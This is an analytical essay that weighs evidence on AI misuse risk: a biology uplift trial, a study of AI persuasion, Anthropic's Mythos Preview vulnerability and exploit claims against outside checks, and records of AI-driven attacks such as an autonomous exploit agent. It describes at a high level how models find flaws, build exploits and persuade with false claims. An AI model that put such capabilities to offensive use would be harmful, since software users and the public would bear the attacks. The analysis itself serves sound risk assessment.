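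This calculation follows Hong and colleagues in using a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test raises the multiple to 2.8 and the required success rate to 22 per cent. The exact test that Hong and colleagues used for small numbers is also stricter than the simple formula, so the safer figure is 22 per cent, or about 17 successes among the 77 people with models.

The trial could therefore reliably detect only a rise to roughly three times the base rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise to about 12 per cent, so it cannot rule out an effect of that size.

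"No significant difference" means only that chance could easily explain the gap between the groups. The interval around the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a model that cuts the success rate by about three-quarters and also one that multiplies it by 2.6. The data don't support a claim that mid-2025 models made novices five times as likely to complete this work, but the models could have raised the success rate by a third.

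Even a small effect could matter if it helped people make a weapon that could kill thousands. If models multiply a success rate of 6.6 per cent by 1.3, about two more novices in every hundred succeed. But success in this trial was a long way from making a weapon. The organisers provided the laboratory and supplies, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately, without combining them into one project.

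The trial also does not settle the question for the models of 2026. Participants mainly used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 and related models, and got access to GPT-5 only two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and point to newer biology tools that make fewer errors in analysing sequences. Better models could remove the errors that held people back in assembling DNA, but it is less clear that they could replace a video of someone doing the work. The results appeared six months after the last session. Developers release new models every few months, so by the time a trial this long is published, stronger models will have replaced the ones it tested.

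### Persuasion in conversation

Researchers have found much larger effects in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the work and employs several of the authors. The researchers published the data, the code and only 24 transcripts, so outsiders can repeat the calculations but cannot read most of what the models wrote.

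In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Some participants instead chatted with a model about a neutral subject, and their ratings served as the baseline.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
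|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human persuaders had good reason to try, since the best of the experts could win £1,000. The debaters included four world champions, who helped choose the topics and had paid time to prepare. For the coached round, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The margin of error on each of the AI's leads was about 1.5 points either way, compared with more than 8 percentage points on the main result of the trial by Hong and colleagues.

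The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Participants could rarely tell when a claim was false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so someone who wanted to spread lies would lose little persuasive power.

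A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The paper accurately describes the AI as more than three times as effective, but the difference was about 15 pence, from money participants had just received. A large gift or a vote may be much harder to influence.

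### From a changed mind to a harmed society

This is close to a full test of the narrow claim that a model can change opinions in a text conversation. Covert propaganda or election manipulation would require several other things, the first being that the change lasts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance.

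The manipulator also has to reach people and hold their attention. Participants in the study received about £12 an hour, whereas people can easily ignore a stranger's message on their phone. Online services may also block automated accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach can matter more than skill for mass persuasion. They also note that researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive, so labels may be a weak defence.

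The effect on an election would depend on how many voters the AI reaches and when, as an invented example shows. Suppose a campaign gets 100,000 voters to have one such conversation each. Suppose also, though the study does not establish this, that a shift of one point on the scale means 1 per cent of them vote differently. Conversations held most of a year before the election would gain the AI 1,900 votes and human persuaders 400. On election day, the AI would gain 12,900 and human persuaders 7,300. Either AI result could decide a close local contest, but national elections are seldom that close.

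The human campaign would also need about 23,000 hours of conversation, while an AI can hold thousands of conversations at once. In the marginal-risk formula, AI may increase the number of attempts more than the success rate. An experiment that compares one AI conversation with one human conversation doesn't measure this difference in scale. It also leaves out the opposing campaign, which may use the same models, and whatever else the voters would have read or heard. If the AI replaces a misleading leaflet, its false claims may add little harm.

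The models in this study, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were already in general use. They are therefore part of the baseline for judging any new model, and the findings are only weak grounds for withholding one. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of single conversations, not whether repeated ones would sustain or increase the change in opinion.

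## Checking a developer's own figures: Claude Mythos Preview

A claim about hacking is easier to check than a claim about biology. A model can search real software for flaws, and the software's maintainers can confirm whether the flaws exist. But someone must first report the flaws to them, and researchers normally keep a flaw secret until a repair is ready. So when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, outsiders could examine only a handful of the findings behind its warning. Anthropic has since published running totals, and software maintainers, a competitor and a government institute have tested parts of the claim.

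### What Anthropic claimed in April

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something the software should prevent, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is a working method, usually a program, for using one or more vulnerabilities in an attack. A severity rating (low, medium, high or critical) is a judgement of how much damage an attacker could do with a vulnerability, and how easily.

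Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", including some in every major operating system and browser. It described them as zero-days, meaning the software's developers had not known about them. It also called the model a leap in the ability to find and exploit flaws.

The company's researchers published technical details the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They described a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They also described a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that gave an attacker anywhere on the internet full control of certain servers. Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD flaw and wrote a working exploit for it with no human help after the first request.

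More than 99 per cent of the findings were still awaiting repair by maintainers, so Carlini and colleagues kept the details secret. They published hashes instead, which are short codes computed from a document. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. A hash proves that Anthropic had a file, but not that the file describes a real flaw. The researchers acknowledged that the file could be empty.

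They also reported that security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them. If the rest were similar, the researchers wrote, the model had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. The headline number in April therefore depended on the assumption that the unreviewed reports were like the 198 reviewed ones.

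### From 23,019 findings to "nearly 3,900"

On 22 May, Anthropic published much fuller figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. It had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. Most worked for six security firms that Anthropic had engaged, and Anthropic's own staff did a small number of the checks.

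The reviewers judged 1,587 of the 1,752 findings (90.6 per cent) to be real, and confirmed 1,094 (62.4 per cent) as both real and of high or critical severity. Of the rest, 165 were not vulnerabilities, and 493, about three times as many, were real but less serious than the model had rated them.

Anthropic then estimated that it was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities in open-source code. That is 62.4 per cent of 6,202, or about 3,870. The estimate assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings will pass review as often as the checked ones.

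There is good reason to doubt this assumption. Carlini and colleagues had written that Anthropic sorted the findings itself and sent the most severe to human reviewers first. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that the software security company Echo also warned that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample. If the unchecked findings pass half as often as the reviewed ones, the total falls to about 2,500. It would fall below 2,000 only if fewer than about one in five of the unchecked findings passed, so "thousands" is a much safer claim than "nearly 3,900".

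The larger sample also weakened the April result. Of the 1,587 findings that proved real, 69 per cent kept a high or critical rating. That is well below April's 89 per cent, even though this test is looser than exact agreement with the model. Carlini and colleagues had stated their assumption openly, but it did not hold. The first 198 reports may have been the clearest cases.

The true-positive rate of about 90 per cent also depends on the kind of flaw. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data where it shouldn't. A standard tool detects these automatically when the program runs, so the model can check a suspected error before reporting it. Carlini and colleagues noted that this near-perfect check isn't available for logic errors, such as a login page that lets someone in without a password. The rate for memory errors may not apply to logic errors.

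By May, outside firms had reviewed few of the nearly 17,000 findings that the model rated medium or low. They had reviewed 1,900 findings across all severities, most of which the model had rated high or critical. Some of the lower-rated findings could turn out to be serious, which would raise the total.

Anthropic published a still larger number for Project Glasswing, which gave companies restricted access to the model. It said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical vulnerabilities in one month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of these vulnerabilities. The partners were searching their own software, often with usage credits from Anthropic, and outsiders have no list to check the total against.

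### From report to repair

Anthropic keeps two public records of its findings in open-source software, a dashboard with running totals and a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted only 27 ledger entries marked as fixed (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). He went through the ledger again in September, after Anthropic had updated it, for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

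The latest update is from 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) compared it with the August version. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still reported the November totals on 30 November.

| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings by Claude models | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
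| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 4,576 (91.4%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as withdrawn in the ledger | – | 245 | 419 |

The November totals cover all Claude models, no longer Mythos Preview alone. The top row counts "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produced, before anyone has looked at them. Maintainers can't repair a flaw that nobody has told them about, so a fairer measure of repairs is the share of reported findings that they have patched. That share rose from 6 per cent in May to 12 per cent in November. Some critics divide repairs by candidates instead, as Garrity did in calculating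 that maintainers had fixed 0.8 per cent of the findings.

Twelve per cent is still low, perhaps because maintainers of open-source software have limited time. Many are volunteers, some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, and a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. A more damaging explanation is that maintainers looked at many of the reports and did not think them worth acting on. The dashboard doesn't show which explanation is right, because it counts a report as "acknowledged" once the maintainer has responded in any way. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside review, and it warns that these may include false positives. In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that most reports were too recent for repairs. That explanation is weaker now, though it still applies to the newest reports.

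Garrity questioned the true-positive rate because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. A withdrawal can mean that Anthropic retracted a wrong finding, that the flaw was already known, or that somebody edited the entry, which changes its hash and so creates a new entry. For findings whose details are still secret, a withdrawn entry shows only the hash and the date, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 419 withdrawals were false alarms.

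They also cannot reconcile the two records. In August the dashboard counted 421 patched findings and the ledger counted 202 fixed ones, a gap of 219. By November the gap had grown to 412. Anthropic may mark findings as fixed in the ledger only at a later stage, but its glossary does not define "fixed". Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to help compile the ledger and had not reviewed it enough. Poor bookkeeping is a reason to give less weight to any single total, but it would not show that the flaws are imaginary.

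Three of Anthropic's November figures were lower than in October, including the number of findings reported to maintainers. Many reported findings were duplicates of Anthropic's own earlier ones, so previous totals had counted some flaws more than once. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. According to EconoTimes, the ledger now labels 1,654 of its 7,349 entries as duplicates. Anthropic's true-positive rate still includes duplicates, as well as real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. On the dashboard, Anthropic (2026) calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slower, guide to impact.

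Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These cases confirm that the model was finding real flaws, but also show that other people could find them at about the same time without it, which lowers the marginal risk from those flaws.

### Who decides what is severe

In September, Garrity compared severity ratings for all the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

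Help Net Security reported on a review of 27 of the flaws with an entry in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, but only one remained critical after independent scoring and the maintainers' assessments. Thirteen of the model's ratings were too high and one was too low. However, the number rated high or critical fell only from 23 to 17, so the model more often exaggerated how bad a serious flaw was than mistook a trivial flaw for a serious one.

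In one case, Mythos Preview rated a flaw in Temporal, a program for managing automated tasks, as critical and described an attacker taking control of other users' tasks. The maintainers rated the flaw 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model that reads only the source code cannot easily determine who holds such credentials in practice.

The Temporal case supports this innocent explanation of the gap. Maintainers may also have a motive to play down flaws in their own software, and they have rated only a small minority of the findings. But the gap may still undermine Anthropic's April headline, which called the flaws "high-severity" based largely on ratings from the model that had found them. Anthropic's contractors had checked only 198 ratings at that point. The maintainer's rating is normally a better guide to what an attacker could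 do, because the maintainer knows how people use the software.

The maintainers' judgements allow a rough correction to the May figures. The maintainers confirmed 56 per cent as many high or critical ratings as Claude had given (51.3 divided by 91.5). If 90.6 per cent of the 6,202 findings are real, and 56 per cent of those deserve their rating, about 3,150 remain. If duplicates are as common among these as in the November ledger, the total falls to about 2,400. Both steps extrapolate from small and unrepresentative samples, but the result is still in the thousands.

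### Three checks by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. In April the model completed one of the institute's two ranges in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. Chance could easily produce that difference with so few attempts, but any complete success mattered because Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both ranges. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reproduces the institute's summary, which calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

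The institute's results also limit the claim. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. A good result on a range is therefore stronger evidence of risk to poorly defended organisations than to banks or power companies.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provided the best evidence that the findings matter to the people who have to repair them. Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla spent its engineers' time on the repairs, which shows that it took the flaws seriously. The difference between the models is only one possible cause of the increase, because Mozilla also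 had more practice by then and may have searched more of the code.

The result was very different for curl, a program that transfers data for a vast number of other programs. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings from Mythos Preview. According to Garrity, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a vulnerability. Root.cz's *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic* reported that the vulnerability was low in severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing, and said he saw no evidence that it found problems at a markedly higher rate than earlier tools.

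Five findings are a small sample, but if the true-positive rate were 90.6 per cent for every project, the chance of three or more false alarms among five independent findings would be less than 1 per cent. More likely, the rate differs from project to project. Curl is an unusually hard target because AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding flaws, says that it had discovered five vulnerabilities in curl and that its software checks proposed changes to the code. Stenberg's experience is therefore good evidence about software that people have already searched with AI, but weaker evidence about the many projects that nobody has searched this way.

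### Eight cheap models and one famous flaw

AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, made the most influential challenge to Anthropic's account. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight cheap models, most of them with open weights, the piece of FreeBSD code containing the flaw Anthropic had showcased, and all eight found it. The cheapest cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure usage). The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by the website State of AI, said Fort had replicated Anthropic's findings "using older, cheaper, public models".

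"Replication" is too strong a word for Fort's test, because he had already done part of the work. He selected the one faulty function, told the models that it handled data arriving from the network, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. The models therefore didn't have to search the rest of the code. Fort acknowledged this, and wrote that his test did not show that open models could find the flaw and exploit it on their own.

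The cheap models did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw, which depends on a subtle property of computer arithmetic. One found the whole chain of errors and another came close, but a third labelled the code robust. Fort concluded that ability in this field is "jagged", meaning that a model that excels at one task may fail at another.

Chase Brower, a reader of Fort's article, then gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, which the original test had not included, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort followed up by running six models three times each on both the faulty and the repaired code. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, and only one model was right every time.

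False alarms matter most in a large search. The core of FreeBSD has about 35,000 files. Suppose, for illustration, that 35 of them contain a serious flaw and that a model flags all 35 and two-thirds of the rest. Its user would have more than 23,000 warnings to read, and about one in 670 would be right. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower for ordinary files than for repaired code, which looks very much like the faulty original. But even a small rate would produce far more false warnings than true ones.

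Fort answered with a search of a whole codebase, described in *System Over Model*. A simple program has a cheap model read every file separately, list possible flaws and then review its own list several times. Fort first ran the program with six models on the complete 1,653-line file that had contained the FreeBSD flaw. The models detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the repaired version. The repeated reviews removed most of the false alarms about this flaw, but Fort did not count false alarms about anything else in the file.

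He then scanned the whole core of FreeBSD with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. The scan took ten hours and turned up hundreds of suspected flaws. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 that the program ranked highest, with help from AI coding assistants, and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one bug in the same part of the system as the showcase flaw. Another was a memory error, about 26 years old, whose severity the FreeBSD security team had not yet decided. All the experiments, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in total.

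This is evidence that cheap public models can find unknown bugs without a person pointing to the right lines. It narrows the gap that Anthropic described, especially since Anthropic also assigned each copy of its model to a different file. But Fort had tuned his instructions for this kind of memory error, and he did not show that the original FreeBSD flaw would have ranked among the 40 that people examined. He also accepted that the program would probably miss many of the more complex flaws his company had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

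Both companies' cost figures are open to the objection that they leave out much of the search. Anthropic said the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Fort compared the price of Anthropic's open-ended search with that of a cheap test on a file known to contain a flaw. An attacker also pays for the runs that fail, so the useful figure is the cost of the whole search divided by the number of flaws worth exploiting.

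Public models were already good at finding flaws, as Anthropic had said before Fort did. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Anthropic reported when it released Opus 4.6 in February that the model had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code, each validated by Anthropic staff or an outside researcher. This gives a baseline for the April claim. Mythos Preview added scale and depth to the search for flaws.

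### From flaw to exploit

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about a different skill, the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploits and combine these into complete attacks. They called this a primary reason for the restricted release. Fort's experiments barely tested this skill. His eight models could explain how someone might attack the FreeBSD server, but none found the method Mythos Preview used to fit a long attack into a small space. Several proposed alternatives, but nobody has tried them.

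The most quoted evidence comes from a test on Firefox. Anthropic took 50 known flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code on web pages, and gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 five attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview built a working exploit in 181 of its 250 attempts, and Opus 4.6 did so in two.

Help Net Security pointed out three caveats to this roughly 90-fold difference. Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the test. Each attempt began with a flaw that someone had already found. Anthropic also removed the sandbox, the barrier that stops a faulty web page from reaching the rest of the computer, along with other protections. A success in this benchmark is therefore one step of an attack and would not by itself take over a Firefox user's computer.

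The missing sandbox is a fair objection to citing the 181 successes as proof that the model can break into browsers. The objection does not apply to everything Anthropic claimed, because Carlini and colleagues also described an exploit that combined four flaws and did escape a browser's sandbox. They kept the details of that exploit secret, so in April readers had to take this stronger claim on trust, although they could inspect the conditions behind the 181 successes.

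Other results in the same post show the limits of the model's ability. It found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but failed to exploit any of them even after several thousand scans, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did write exploits that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of the machine. The researchers also gave it known Linux flaws. It picked 40 as promising and exploited more than half of them, though for a few of those it referred to exploits that others had already published.

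An independent company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the FreeBSD flaw with a person's guidance, whereas Mythos Preview needed none. This saves a skilled attacker time, and it could let an unskilled one succeed where they would otherwise fail, if the model works as well for them. Anthropic's evidence on that point is an anecdote in which some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by the next morning. They were still engineers at the company that built the model, so the anecdote is no substitute for a controlled trial of the kind researchers have run in biology.

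By late May, Mythos Preview had the highest scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two new academic tests of exploit-building whose development Anthropic had supported. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, came close on most of these measures. At least on these tests, the lead that justified the restriction in April had shrunk considerably within seven weeks.

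### A verdict on each part

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, treats Anthropic's assessments and the independent ones together as evidence of significant advances in finding flaws, building exploits and automating attacks. The evidence is less even when each part of Anthropic's claim is considered separately.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model found thousands of high-severity flaws | Partly supported | Reviewers confirmed over a thousand by May; the rest is an estimate, and maintainers often give lower ratings |
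| They include flaws in every major operating system and browser | Not yet testable | The public records cover only open-source software |
| It finds flaws much better than earlier models | Partly supported | Mozilla's repairs point that way, while cheap models also find real flaws and curl gained little |
| It builds exploits much better than earlier models | Supported for April 2026 | Outside tests agree on the direction, though nobody has repeated the 90-fold comparison |
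| People without security training can use it to build exploits | Not yet testable | Only Anthropic has reported such cases |

Part of the evidence for the claim about operating systems and browsers is now public. Garrity complained in June that the showcase FreeBSD flaw was missing from Anthropic's ledger. That flaw now appears in the dashboard's list of published flaws, as do two in Linux that let an ordinary user take control of the machine. Flaws in closed products such as Windows would have to be confirmed by the products' makers or by the documents behind Anthropic's hashes. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to shorten the disclosure period for high and critical flaws from January 2027, to 30 days, so outsiders should be able to check its later findings sooner.

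## Comparing the warning with recorded misuse

A warning that people will misuse a model is a prediction, which readers can later compare with recorded misuse. The comparison is fair only if the record covers the kind of attacker, harm and access that the warning described. It also has to cover enough time, because misuse is slow to appear in it. An attacker has to obtain the model and carry out the attack, the victim has to notice, an investigator has to work out that the attacker used AI, and somebody has to publish the finding. Some cases drop out at every step, and attackers have little reason to reveal which model they used.

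Attacks can take a long time to come to light even when AI plays no part. In *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on hackers, found that attacks on the flaws it studied came to light a median of 31 days after the flaw became public. The mean was 564 days, because attackers still use flaws that are many years old. A record that ends in June 2026 can therefore show little of what attackers will do with models that appeared in April.

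### Attacks on flaws that AI discovered

VulnCheck keeps a list of vulnerabilities for which it has evidence of real attacks. Its researcher Patrick Garrity, who also examined Anthropic's disclosure ledger, compared this list with 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI (*State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026). Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, compared with about 1.4 per cent of vulnerabilities in general. Only 126 of Anthropic's findings from Project Glasswing were in the public catalogue by then, and attackers had exploited one of those. Garrity concluded that people had overhyped AI's ability to find vulnerabilities relative to the evidence so far, and that its impact had been "real but modest".

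The two percentages are less comparable than they look. Garrity got 1.4 per cent by dividing the 495 flaws of any age that joined the exploited list in the half-year by the number of flaws published in those six months, which must have been about 35,000. The 1.3 per cent is the share exploited within one group of AI-discovered flaws, most of which attackers have had little time to use. A fairer comparison would follow all flaws published in the same months. Garrity gives part of that figure. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, which is about 0.6 per cent of 35,000. By this measure, attackers may have exploited a larger share of AI-discovered flaws than of others, although some of the 14 cases may have taken longer than 31 days.

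The numbers are also small. With 14 cases among 1,061, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. The rate for Anthropic's 126 flaws is even less certain because it rests on a single case. If attackers exploited those flaws at the overall rate of 1.4 per cent, there would be a 47 per cent chance of seeing one case or none.

The rate can also fall while the number of attacks grows. Compared with the previous six months, published flaws rose by 45 per cent and newly exploited ones by 10 per cent, so the rate fell by about a quarter. VulnCheck's list also doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or how much damage they did, since a single flaw can be used in one break-in or thousands.

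Garrity's most worrying result is that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month was almost the same as in 2024 and 2025, and the share exploited by the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 per cent. So most of the speedup seems to have come from flaws that attackers took more than a month to exploit. AI may have helped the attackers, but better detection would also shorten the measured time, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

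Totals also differ between databases. Recorded Future counted 215 exploited flaws in the same half-year, fewer than half of VulnCheck's 495. Comparing figures from one database over time is therefore a better way to tell whether attacks are increasing. Recorded Future's count, for example, was 34 per cent higher than a year earlier.

Garrity said it was too early to tell whether exploitation would catch up with discovery. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) noted that Project Glasswing began only in April, and comparable programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI in May. If 80 days is typical, about half of the flaws published in mid-April that will eventually be attacked would not yet have been on the list at the end of June.

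### Why defenders' discoveries are a poor sample

People reported most of the 1,061 flaws so that maintainers could fix them. A low rate of attacks on these flaws may mean that defenders fixed them before attackers could exploit them, which is what Anthropic hoped to achieve by giving defenders early access.

Attackers who use AI to find a flaw keep it secret. It becomes known only if somebody catches them using it, and even then an investigator may not realise that AI was involved. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The criminals had planned to use the exploit against many targets, and Google thought it might have stopped them in time. A count of flaws that defenders credit to AI can easily miss such a case.

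Attackers can also use AI to exploit flaws that people discovered without it, and VulnCheck's comparison counts these as ordinary flaws. Garrity's data can therefore help show whether attackers prefer AI-discovered flaws, but not how often attackers use AI. To find that out, investigators would have to start with break-ins and determine which tools the attackers used in each one.

### Google's report of November 2026

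Google's investigators start with recorded attacks. On 8 September 2026, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quoted them as saying that they had "not yet observed" attackers running fully autonomous operations against real targets. They had observed such operations by 16 November, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared under the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Anyone who had cited the September statement as proof that the danger was imaginary would have been out of date by November.

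According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (2026), the main evidence came from a server that an attacker had left exposed. It held a system called exploit_agent, which looked for flaws in popular web applications after their makers had released fixes, wrote exploits for those flaws and launched them without human approval. The server also held data stolen from victims. In notes, the operator described the system as a pilot.

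This is good evidence that at least one attacker has automated the whole sequence from discovery to attack, but weaker evidence of how much harm the automation has done. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* noted that Google does not say how many victims there were or establish that an exploit written by the system led to the stolen data. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's authors, told Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that the attacker had used the models to gain unauthorised access to organisations. But the same server held other tools, and an outsider can't tell how much of the data the attacker would have stolen with those alone.

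The system also worked on flaws that already had a fix, so it mainly threatened organisations that were slow to install updates. Anthropic's April warning had focused more on flaws that nobody knew about. The two dangers require different defences, and evidence of one does not confirm the other.

Google's figures on zero-day exploits are closer to Anthropic's warning. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. Ordinary variation would rarely produce such a jump. But the figure covers only one month and includes all zero-day exploits, whether people or AI wrote them. More attackers, better detection or a few large campaigns could all have raised it. Even combined with the exploit_agent finding, it doesn't show that autonomous AI nearly tripled the number of zero-day exploits, because exploit_agent worked on a different kind of flaw.

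Counts of exploits posted online are even less reliable. After fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared that did not work, because AI had made it easy to produce something that looked like an attack. The security community had to check each one.

Google did not name the models connected to exploit_agent, but said that some were frontier models and others ran on the attacker's own machines. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used the free hacking tool ARTEX against organisations worldwide since at least August, most often with Chinese models such as DeepSeek's (summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, 2026). If cheap, widely available models are enough for these attacks, withholding a different model would not have prevented them. A stronger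 model might still let the same attackers succeed more often.

An attacker may use an autonomous system but do the damage by other means. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who set up DeepSeek to find and attack targets by itself. The confirmed damage came from the hacker's manual work.

### What an incident database counts

Single cases cannot show a trend, so some researchers collect them. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which the attackers used AI, or credible sources suspected that they had. It gives each case one of three grades.

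| Grade | Cases | What the grade requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI, with evidence such as provider logs or recovered prompts |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces, such as code that looks as if a model wrote it |
| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own word |

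The grades reflect the strength of the evidence that the attacker used AI, not how much the AI helped or whether the attack worked. For example, one of the confirmed cases is a 2024 attempt to use a cloned voice to impersonate the chief executive of the software company LastPass.

A case can also be confirmed by a single source with a stake in the matter, such as a developer's statement about its own model. Only 57 of the 289 cases had two or more independent publishers. Another 201 had one, and 31 were known only through another incident database.

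The database listed 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for the first ten and a half months of 2026. The share in which AI carried out at least part of the attack itself, instead of only assisting a person, rose from 16 to 45 per cent. Both changes fit the warnings, but the compilers stress that the database counts published reports. An increase can mean there were more attacks, investigators looked harder for signs of AI, or AI made an attack more newsworthy. Attacks that nobody noticed are missing, and there is no matching count of attacks without AI.

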